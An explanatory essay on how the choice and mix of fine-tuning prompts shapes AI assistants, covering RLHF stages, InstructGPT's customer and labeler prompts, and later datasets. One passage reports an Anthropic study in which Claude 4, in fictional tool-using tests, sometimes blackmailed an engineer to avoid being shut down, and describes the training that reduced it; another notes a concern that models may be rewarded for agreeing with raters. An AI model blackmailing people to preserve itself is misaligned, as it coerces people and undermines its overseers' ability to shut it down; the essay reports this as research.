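# Whose requests define the target of assistant fine-tuning

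## What are fine-tuning prompts, and who supplies them?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model (a program that predicts text) trained in two rounds. The first round, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of text and produces a program that can continue almost any passage. The second round, fine-tuning, trains that program to answer requests. The requests used in fine-tuning come from paid writers, customers who were using the product for their own purposes, or other language models.

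Each request is a prompt, which is everything the model receives before it responds. A prompt may include a pasted document, an image or earlier turns of the conversation as well as the latest question. Developers train on tens of thousands to a million or more prompts. The prompt distribution is the share of these prompts that goes to each kind of user, task and language.

### One request, stage by stage

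Suppose an office worker pastes a 300-word message to a supplier into an assistant and types "shorten this email". How well the assistant shortens it depends on several stages of training, and such requests play a different part in each.

Requests play almost no role in pretraining. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are largely random. Training then gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it ranks likely words highest. This procedure treats a request like any other passage. If someone types "shorten this email" into a model fresh from pretraining, it may continue the email or add a second instruction. Lambert (2026) gives a similar example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on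 fine-tuning, where such a model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer assembles pairs of prompts and good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. For the office worker's request, the pair would contain the instruction, the pasted message and a competent 80-word version of it. People used to write most of these responses, but Lambert reports that stronger models have largely taken over because they now write better ones than most people can at that scale.

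Fine-tuning still uses next-word prediction, but developers mask the prompt. The model receives the request as input, and training corrects only its predictions of the response. The model therefore learns how to respond in the situation the prompt sets up, such as a request for a shorter email, rather than how to write such requests.

Imitation has limits, since there is no single right way to shorten an email. It is also easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which the model generates two or more responses to the same prompt and a judge picks the best. For example, one response might shorten the email to three sentences but omit the delivery date, while another keeps the date but cuts barely a third of the text. The judge may be another language model or a labeler, a person whom the developer pays to write prompts, write responses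 or compare responses. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model comparison less than a cent. Both kinds of judge assess responses only relative to each other, so the preferred response may still be poor.

Nobody can compare every response a model will produce, so the developer trains a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for the sort of response that judges preferred. It is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons contain no information about which requests matter more, such as whether shortening emails matters more than debugging code.

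The last stage is reinforcement learning. The training system draws a prompt from a stored set, the model generates responses, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. For example, the model might produce eight shortened versions of our email, and the ones that keep the delivery date would score best. The model has no example response to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the prompts used in this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, had no human labels. The developer added only the prompts, while the model generated the responses and the reward model scored them.

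Real training is more complicated than this. A developer can use a separate set of prompts for each stage, so a given request may not pass through all of them. Lambert also describes recent models that go through many rounds. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer often replaces the reward model. Emails have no answer key, but a developer can attach a rubric to the prompt, with criteria such as "keeps the delivery date" and "runs to fewer than 100 words", and have a language model mark each response against it. All of these variants still need prompts.

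### Three sources of prompts

The oldest way to get prompts is to pay people to write them. The developer decides whom to hire and what kinds of request to ask for, and the labeler makes up the request, probably imagining a need they don't have. Sometimes the same person also judges the answers. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the labeler holds a conversation with the model and chooses between two replies. Lambert relays a worry, which he traces to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, that people who rate answers to their own questions may reward a model for agreeing with them. Paying people to write responses matters less than it did, but prompts remain a main use of human labour, and Lambert says that they "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model".

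Customer logs are stored records of what users of a deployed product typed and received. Users write these requests for their own purposes, without training in mind. For example, an office worker who asks for a shorter email has a real email and a reason to shorten it. The developer samples and filters the logged requests to choose which ones to train on. A labeler or a model, rather than the user, usually judges the responses.

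A language model can also write the requests. The developer chooses the model and its instructions, and often supplies existing prompts as seeds for it to vary. OpenAI describes using its models to generate prompts and multilingual examples, and mentions filling in areas where training data is "sparse or imbalanced". Often a model also judges the responses. In that case, if the request is to shorten an email, no person wanted it shortened and no person looked at the result, although people wrote the initial instructions and may have written the seeds.

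Large developers combine these sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material. It confirms that Anthropic used both user data and synthetic data, and adds that the company may draw on its employees' use of unreleased models, but it gives no proportions. For the older Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a company document that names paid contractors, users who had opted in and data from inside Anthropic as sources.

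### The person who asks and the person who judges

When prompts come from logged conversations, the person who typed the request rarely decides which answer was better. Most developers keep the details private, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA published more than 40,000 human comparisons and described how they collected them in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The prompts came from two public collections of conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat. ShareGPT holds ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered. Two contractors recruited and managed over 6,400 labelers in 77 countries and regions to judge the responses. For each pair of responses, three to five labelers each chose the better one, rated it from "slightly better" to "much better", and explained the choice in a sentence or two.

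These labelers didn't know the people whose requests they were reading, and in longer conversations they also didn't see the replies those people were responding to. Wang and colleagues wanted no text from ChatGPT in their data, so they replaced its earlier replies with replies from other models. Suppose our office worker had read ChatGPT's first attempt and typed "still too long". The labeler would see that complaint under a different attempt, which the office worker never read and might have been happy with.

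Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", and that a labeler working from the text alone may misread what the user meant. The office worker may want a shorter email because the supplier reads messages on a phone, or because a manager complained about the tone of the last one. Version A suits the first reason rather well, but whether it suits the second depends on which sentences it leaves out. Neither reason appears in the prompt, so the labeler has to guess, and the reward model then learns from that guess.

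Some products ask users to judge responses. ChatGPT has asked users to choose between two responses shown side by side, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are common. Lambert notes that products differ in whether they use these votes for training or only to compare models. Anthropic lists conversations that users submit as feedback among its sources of training data. When a developer trains on the votes, the users who vote both write the prompts and judge the responses.

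### Prompts, judgments and written rules

Anthropic tells the public that, in the later part of training, the model generates several responses to "a given prompt" and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic does not specify in this explanation who supplies the prompt.

Discussions of whose values an assistant reflects tend to run together three separate choices: which prompts the developer trains on, whose judgments score the responses, and what the written specification contains. A written specification is any document that states how the assistant should behave. Labeling instructions are one example. Wang and colleagues told their labelers to mark down answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. The longer documents that companies publish about their models' intended conduct are also written specifications.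 Anthropic (2026) says the goal of fine-tuning Claude Opus 5.5 is an effective assistant whose behavior fits the values in the company's constitution, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec.

A developer can change the prompts, the labelers or the labelers' instructions and leave the other two alone. If school homework replaces office emails as the source of prompts, the model trains on different tasks for different people. If the developer instead hires labelers who dislike bluntness, the shortened emails come out politer and probably longer. If the developer only adds an instruction that no summary may drop a date, version A loses every time.

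Most of the theory concerns labelers' judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons for a developer to heed them. On the "extension" model, labelers stand in for the designers, who lack the time to look at every case and may overrule any verdict they dislike. On the "evidence" model, a verdict is evidence about some fact, such as whether the shortened email is still accurate or whether most people would find it curt. On the "authority" model, labelers are a representative sample of the public, and their decision carries weight because of who they are, whether or not it matches any correct answer.

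A developer who wants labelers to stand in for it should test them against its own answers. That test makes little sense for a representative sample, where disagreement is expected. But all three models start once a labeler has a prompt and some responses to look at. Coyne groups the design decisions into selecting labelers, instructing them, validating their work and aggregating their verdicts. None of these covers the mix of prompts, such as whether requests to shorten emails should make up one prompt in a hundred or one in five. As a result, a panel of labelers could represent the public perfectly and still spend all its time on requests from a very unusual set of users.

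The written documents don't settle it either. A constitution can require an assistant to be honest and considerate without specifying how many of the training prompts should come from nurses, programmers or Korean speakers. Lambert also points out that although OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, nobody outside the company knows exactly how it translates into the data OpenAI collects.

In a working pipeline, these choices affect one another. Wang and colleagues discarded any item for which even one labeler had marked neither response as valid. They also discarded items on which labelers still disagreed widely after outlying votes were removed, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some labelers had missed something important. This is a sensible way to get cleaner judgments, but discarding an item also removes its prompt. If labelers can't agree on how blunt a shortened email should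 be, that request is dropped from the training set, and the mix of prompts shifts slightly towards requests on which people already agree.

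## How can a set of prompts specify behaviour?

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards behaviour that raises its average score over the training prompts. The more often a kind of request appears in the training set, the more it counts towards that average. A developer may never have decided how much office emails matter compared with school homework, but the mix of prompts sets their relative weight anyway. The behavioural target that results from the choice and frequency of prompts is an implicit specification.

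### The average that training raises

Lambert gives the objective in a form equivalent to this:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt and $D$ is the prompt distribution, so $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ means the average over prompts drawn from $D$.
- $\pi$ is the model in training. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and $y$ is one response drawn with those probabilities.
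- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that response.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if they are identical.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

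The developer chooses $D$. In most reinforcement learning, such as training a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, the program's own actions determine which situation comes next. Lambert points out that language models are usually different, because the next prompt comes from the stored set regardless of what the model has just written. The model is therefore trained only on prompts that the developer put in the set.

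Now sort the prompts into groups, such as emails, homework and code. Let $w_g$ be the share of prompts in group $g$, and let $J_g$ be the same average taken over that group alone. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_g w_g\,J_g(\pi)$$

and each group's share is its weight. If 10,000 of 50,000 prompts are emails, emails have a weight of 0.2. A change to the model that gains one point on emails and loses 0.3 points on everything else lowers the total, since 0.2 × 1 is less than 0.8 × 0.3. If the developer then adds 50,000 coding prompts, the weight of emails falls to 0.1, though nobody touched the emails.

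A group's influence depends on how much judges agree about responses to its requests, as well as on its share of the prompts. In the reward model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, the gap between two responses' scores represents the odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. Requests on which judges reliably agree therefore produce wider gaps, and the model being fine-tuned can increase its reward more on each of them than on a request that divides people.

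### One prompt, two groups of users

The weights matter most when a model has to give one answer to people who want different things. Suppose many users type exactly "What is a letter of credit?" Nine in ten are students who want 300 words, and the rest are office workers with a supplier on the phone who want 50. The model can't tell the two groups apart.

The best single length depends on how the loss is measured. Under squared error, the loss is the square of the number of words by which the answer is too long or too short, and the best length is the average of what people want, which is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 50 = 275 words. The loss is then 25² = 625 for each student and 225² = 50,625 for each office worker, 81 times as much. Under absolute error, the loss is the number of words itself, and the best length is the 300 words that students want. For every ten users, cutting a word from 300 increases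 the error by one word for nine of them and reduces it by one word for the other, so the total loss rises. The best length would still be 300 if office workers made up 49% of users.

| Length of answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 56,250 | 225 |
| 275 words | 5,625 | 45 |
| 300 words | 6,250 | 25 |

Varying the length at random doesn't help. If the model wrote 300 words nine times in ten and 50 words otherwise, most of the short answers would go to students, and the average absolute error would rise from 25 words to 45.

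Reward models learn from comparisons between responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out the consequences when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the person is a student. If people could report the value of each response as a number, fitting those numbers by least squares would recover the average value across groups. Fitting comparisons instead ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

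Assume the judges divide nine to one, as the users do, and that each picks the answer closest to the length they want. The 300-word answer beats either of the others 90% of the time. The 275-word answer beats the 50-word one 90% of the time but the 300-word one only 10% of the time, so it wins 50% on average. The students get 300 words even if squared error is the better measure of how much a bad length bothers people.

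Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users gain slightly, while the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which response won but not by how much. (Graded ratings, like those that Wang and colleagues collected, supply some of this missing information.) They don't think averaging is always preferable, however, since it can give a lot of power to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

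### When the prompt shows who is asking

The conflict goes away if the office worker types "What is a letter of credit? Two sentences, please." A developer can also attach the information. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), for instance, adds a description of the group to the prompt when the group is known. Either way, the two prompts now differ, so the model can answer one with 50 words and the other with 300.

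In the mathematics, the shares then drop out completely. If the model can set its response to each prompt independently, the best overall policy is simply the best one for every prompt taken alone. Lambert derives it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the starting model gave to each response by $e$ raised to the power of its score divided by $\beta$. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products for that prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model answers the two-sentence request with 50 words 20% of the time and 300 words 80% of the time, and the short answer scores two points higher. With $\beta=1$, the short answer's probability rises to 65%. With $\beta=0.5$, it rises to 93%. $D$ does not appear in the formula, so the prompt set matters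 only through coverage, meaning whether the prompt occurs in $D$ at all. The result is the same whether this prompt makes up half of the training set or one part in a million.

A real model can't treat each prompt independently. It has one set of parameters for all of them, and training ends after a limited number of updates, so rare prompts get fewer corrections. Training on one group of prompts also changes behaviour on the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to the prompt, and OpenAI rewarded a playful style only when those instructions were present. The reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. During training, these metaphors also became more common in responses without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion, even though the instructions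 clearly distinguished the two groups of prompts.

### Prompts that never occur in training

If a kind of prompt is absent from $D$, its weight is zero, so the model's responses to it don't affect $J$. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't directly constrain those responses either, because it is also averaged over prompts from $D$. The responses then depend on generalisation, which is how training on some prompts carries over to others.

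Behaviour learned from a set of prompts sometimes carries over to kinds of prompts that were rare in that set. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It could also answer questions about code, which were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

Anthropic tested Claude 4 in fictional scenarios where it worked on its own with software tools, and it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety prompts had been ordinary chats without tools, and in the unfamiliar setting the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Behaviour in the scenarios improved faster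 when some of those chats included tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, even though the tools were no help with the requests.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model has to generalise too. Its training doesn't determine how it scores responses to requests unlike those it learned from, but it still scores them. Reinforcement learning then favours responses that the reward model mistakenly scores high, so its errors on unfamiliar prompts affect the assistant's behaviour.

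The size of the errors depends on what has changed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model picked the better response 72.3% of the time on familiar data. Translating the prompts into other languages cut this to 70.29%, while replacing some words in the responses with random ones cut it to 65.69%. The loss from translation is small, but translation is a mild test because the question stays the same.

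*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also used each of 17 reward models to train the same assistant. Most of the decent reward models led to similar results. Performance fell significantly when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. It fell even more when the reward model and the assistant were built on different underlying models, so unfamiliar prompts are only one cause of poor results.

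A good benchmark score may not reveal any of this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to its own training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark's prompts can mislead if the two sets differ much. Anthropic met a similar problem when Kutasov and colleagues tried to repair Claude's behaviour with scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Selecting good responses to train on with the company's reward model worked worse than selecting them with a language model that was told what to look for. They believe that the reward model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated for that setting.

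### Written rules and the prompts that exercise them

A written specification affects reinforcement learning mainly through $r$, because judges apply it when they compare responses. $D$ determines how often each rule makes a difference. Suppose the specification requires a shortened email to keep every legal deadline. If no email in the training set contains a deadline, the rule never affects the reward, and the model gets no direct practice in following it. If one prompt in a thousand contains a deadline, the rule applies to 31 prompts in a training set of 31,000, which is about the number InstructGPT had for reinforcement learning.

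The model also needs practice in applying priorities between rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override some of the spec's rules but not others. For example, a user who asks the assistant to roast them should generally get the roast, despite a default rule against abuse. If a training set contained thousands of jokes and insults but no user asking for an insult, the model would get no practice in putting the request above the rule.

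One could object that the document is the real target and the prompts are only a way to teach it. OpenAI describes the Model Spec in roughly these terms, as "an interface, not an implementation", and says it treats training that teaches contrary behaviour as a serious bug. On this view, a missing kind of prompt is a gap in the teaching and doesn't change the target, just as a driving instructor who skips roundabouts doesn't change the traffic code.

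Kutasov and colleagues provide good evidence for the objection. They divided Claude's constitution into sections, had Claude write requests for advice on ethical dilemmas related to each section, and had it rewrite the responses to fit that section. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved behaviour on the blackmail test and two similar tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which are ordinary prose rather than requests with responses. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, so a written text can evidently shape behaviour in situations very different from any training prompt.

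It is risky to assume that training on a document will fill whatever gaps the prompts leave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action and another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. After further training on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, the two models behaved similarly on most chat tests. On tests of independent work with tools, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained on no such documents. The documents described fictional AIs rather than a specification, and OpenAI left out safety training, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

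The objection is right about what counts as a mistake. An assistant that leaves out a legal deadline has broken the rule, whatever its training contained. But a document that asks for helpful answers of a suitable length doesn't settle whether to explain a letter of credit in 50 words or 300. Both lengths comply, so the one the assistant learns to use depends on the mix of prompts and judges.

Even checking a model against the document requires choosing prompts. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec, and found compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often the situations arise in real use. For example, a model that complies on 95% of everyday requests and 60% of sensitive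 ones would score 77.5% on an even mix, but 91.5% if everyday requests outnumbered sensitive ones nine to one.

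## What did customers ask for, and what did paid writers ask for?

Fine-tuning an assistant on customers' logged requests goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, recalled in a conversation with Scale Events that his team had treated the work purely as research until OpenAI was about to sell access to its models. The project combined customers' prompts with prompts that paid labelers wrote for it, and the paper describes both sources in enough detail to compare them.

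### Why labelers wrote the first prompts

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its main language model at the time, in 2020. Customers used it through an API, which let their software send text to the model and get a continuation back. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow requests, so customers learned to phrase them as unfinished documents. One sample prompt in the paper summarizes a Broadway play and then gives the line "This is the outline of the commercial for that play:" for the model to continue. The logs held few of the plain instructions that OpenAI needed to train a model to follow them.

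Labelers filled the gap with three kinds of prompt. For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction with several solved examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. For "user-based" prompts, they wrote requests to match the uses that customers had named when applying for access to the API. Customers therefore had some influence on the data before OpenAI used any of their logs, though the uses they named probably weren't a very good guide to what they would type six months later.

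In January 2021 OpenAI released an early InstructGPT model on the Playground, a web page where customers could type to a model. Customers could now simply ask for things, and their requests became the main source of prompts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the company used only prompts that customers had sent to this early model through the Playground.

That choice left out many people. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 by March 2021. Someone who drafted an email in one of those apps never saw the Playground, so their request could enter the training data only if a developer pasted it there while trying things out.

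### How many prompts came from each source

Ouyang and colleagues give separate counts for the three training datasets:

| Training stage | Labeler-written prompts | Customer prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

Labelers wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning, although the announcement describes that stage as training on responses to customers' prompts and the paper mentions "a small number of labeler-written prompts". The count exaggerates how many separate ideas the labelers had. If a labeler wrote one instruction with five tweets, OpenAI made five training examples from it, each asking about one tweet and showing the other four as solved cases.

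By the last stage the labelers' prompts had gone. The average reward $J$ that reinforcement learning raised ran over customers' prompts alone.

### What customers wanted

Labelers sorted the prompts in the comparison data by use case. The examples here are shortened from ones that Ouyang and colleagues invented to resemble real prompts.

| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a Facebook ad for a product, aimed at parents |
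| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play Marv, a chatbot that gives sarcastic answers |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
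| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Explain how hydrogen and helium differ, using the facts supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |

The office worker's request to shorten an email would count as rewriting. The reinforcement learning prompts had a similar mix, so about 2,000 of the 31,144 would have been rewriting tasks.

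These shares don't measure how often customers made each kind of request, because OpenAI thinned the logs first. It dropped prompts that appeared in full inside another prompt and kept at most about 200 from any one organisation. An organisation that sent 50,000 prompts could contribute no more than one that sent 200. Users contributed an average of six prompts each to reinforcement learning, which implies about 5,200 users. OpenAI also assigned each organisation entirely to training or testing, so its tests measured how well the model served customers whose requests it had not trained on.

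The 96% figure for English came from a language classifier that made mistakes, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or higher. The rest covered more than 20 languages, including Spanish, Swahili and Thai.

### Where the two sources differed

Labelers wrote much longer prompts than customers did, with a median of 324 tokens against 67. The solved examples in few-shot prompts probably account for much of that difference. But labelers' answers to those prompts were shorter, averaging 38 tokens, compared with 88 for their answers to customers' prompts. Classifying a tweet takes one word, while writing an advertisement takes a paragraph or more, so the labeler-written tasks gave the model less practice at writing long responses.

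Customers also seem to have raised sensitive subjects, such as sex, violence and politics, more often than labelers did. Labelers marked 6.9% of the comparison prompts as sensitive, and most of those prompts came from customers. They marked only 0.9% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts, most of which came from labelers. The figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI changed the marking scheme during the project and labelers did not mark every prompt. But it makes sense that the customers' rate would be higher, since someone inventing tasks for an employer has little reason to bring up sex or violence unless asked.

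Requests with a false premise were rare from both customers and paid writers. When asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", InstructGPT replied that there were many theories and listed several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepted such premises because few training prompts contained a false one. Customers with a real task seldom base it on a false premise, and paid writers could easily invent one but would have to think of it or be told to.

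### The comparison with academic collections

Before InstructGPT, researchers had mostly used existing datasets to teach models to follow instructions. FLAN, a collection from Google, drew on 62 public datasets. Its creators wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its items into instructions. For example, a film review labeled "positive" became a request to say whether the reviewer liked the film. A different group built T0, another collection, in much the same way.

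OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection and compared the resulting models with its own on customers' prompts. The FLAN and T0 models were each trained on about 900,000 examples, about seventy times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. They did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written introduction to the prompt, and worse than the model trained only with OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning.

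A longer version of the paper, which OpenAI posted in March 2022, reports that labelers preferred InstructGPT's response to the FLAN model's in 78% of direct comparisons and to the T0 model's in 79%. Against OpenAI's supervised model, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the mix of tasks. Academic datasets favour tasks with answers that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up less than a fifth of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%.

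The experiment doesn't show that real customers' requests make better training material than invented ones. InstructGPT had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, so the fairer comparison is with the supervised model, which learned by imitation, as the FLAN and T0 models did. That model also won easily, and labelers had made up 89% of its prompts. Its advantage must have come largely from those made-up prompts, from the responses labelers wrote, or from both. The experiment changed the prompts and responses together, so it can't separate their effects.

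The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because they came from other customers of the same product. On academic tests, GPT-3 did better. It scored 64.3 out of 100 on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, and reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered the score to 43.7. When OpenAI mixed pretraining text into that stage, the score rose to 59.9. OpenAI calls such losses an "alignment tax" and attributes them to training only on customers' tasks.

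### Whose preferences shaped InstructGPT

An appendix to the paper describes whom the model was aligned to. Labelers wrote the responses and made the comparisons. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined the prompts, so OpenAI was, in the paper's words, "implicitly aligning to what customers think is valuable".

The customer and the person using the customer's product may want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be what those people want. A labeler who saw only the prompt could not have known about the conflict.

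OpenAI had also chosen its customers. According to the longer version of the paper, for most of the project people got access to the API through a waitlist. OpenAI employees were the first on it, which tilted the group towards the company's contacts. OpenAI removed the waitlist for developers in supported countries only on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), two months before it announced InstructGPT. Its policies banned some uses, such as hate speech, so people who wanted those uses had no legitimate way to get such requests into the logs.

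About 40 labelers worked on the project, and 19 of them answered a survey about themselves. Three-quarters of the 19 were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Coyne classes the project under the extension model, in which labelers stand in for the designers, because OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. The typical prompt, the judgments of the responses and the standard for a good judgment thus came from three quite different groups. OpenAI's paper claims only that the method can align a model to a specific group for a specific application, not that this was the right group.

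### Prompts that people wrote on request

Most researchers have no customers, so they have to ask people for prompts. How they ask makes a big difference to what they get.

For the dataset Anthropic released as HH-RLHF in 2022, crowdworkers could set a model a task, ask it a question or discuss any topic that interested them, and they chose the better of two replies at each turn. Chalkidis (2025) notes in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documents, that the workers made up their prompts on the spot instead of drawing on an existing pool. All of them lived in the United States. About 68% were white, roughly four in five were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

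Anthropic chose workers mainly for the "sophistication and variation in their dialogues", according to its explanation, which Coyne quotes. It did not select them for agreement with its researchers. This is a sensible way to get varied data, but it selects for people who are good at thinking of things to say to a chatbot. Most users have a task to finish, and some will make the same request many times in the same words.

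In a separate part of the project, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and to pick the more harmful of two replies. These conversations supplied a little over a quarter of the roughly 160,000 comparisons in the released dataset. No ordinary group of customers would send so many risky requests, and a developer who wants to train a model to refuse them can't wait for enough to turn up in the logs. However, someone paid to pose as a burglar may ask for help differently from a real burglar in ways that matter, such as how openly they state their purpose.

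In March and April 2023, more than 5,000 employees of Databricks, a software company, wrote the 15,011 prompts and responses of Dolly, a dataset that any company could use commercially. Databricks gave them eight categories to choose from, seven of which came from the InstructGPT paper, and examples of each. It told them not to use AI to write anything and not to copy from the web, apart from Wikipedia for some categories.

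The employees worked from much the same list of categories but produced a very different mix. Just over half of Dolly consists of questions, 14% is classification, 10% is extraction and 4.7% is creative writing. Nearly half of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were "generation", though that category also includes practical writing such as replies to emails. A plausible reason for the difference is that the Dolly writers also had to write the responses, and answering a question about volcanoes is far quicker than writing a short story.

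Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, avoided this drift in 2023 by setting the share of each task type itself. For No Robots, it had skilled annotators write 10,000 prompts with responses, including 4,560 for generation, 1,240 for open questions, 1,120 for brainstorming and, in the smallest category, 190 for extraction. The shares match InstructGPT's percentages almost to the decimal, with coding in place of "other", and so reflect what customers asked for in OpenAI's Playground in 2021. Anyone who trains on No Robots today is still following those customers' priorities, most likely without knowing it.

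More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, the collection that Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues released in 2023. Its website let them choose between tasks such as writing an opening request, replying as the assistant or rating someone else's message. They produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, with over 70% in English or Spanish. The project did not label prompts by task, so the share of requests for each task cannot be compared with OpenAI's. In the project's survey of contributors, 89% were male and the median age was 26. Open recruitment brought in mainly young men with an interest in AI. Organisers who want a different group have to seek them out, as the Aya project did when it recruited about 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages, who wrote 204,000 prompts and responses.

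*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) fine-tuned the same models on several of these collections and used GPT-4 to compare their answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. Among mid-sized models, the one trained on a later version of FLAN won 3.2% of the time, compared with 13.7% for Dolly and 58.1% for OpenAssistant. The FLAN result matches OpenAI's finding about academic data, and the gap between Dolly and OpenAssistant shows that two sets of human-written prompts can lead to very different results. But the win rate had a 0.96 correlation with the number of different words in a model's answers, so Dolly's short answers may have hurt it more than its questions did.

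In PRISM, published in 2024, Kirk, Whitefield, Röttger and colleagues studied how the writer affects the prompt. They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models, and recruited groups in Britain and the United States to match the census. Each participant could hold up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to their values, and two about a subject on which people in their community disagree.

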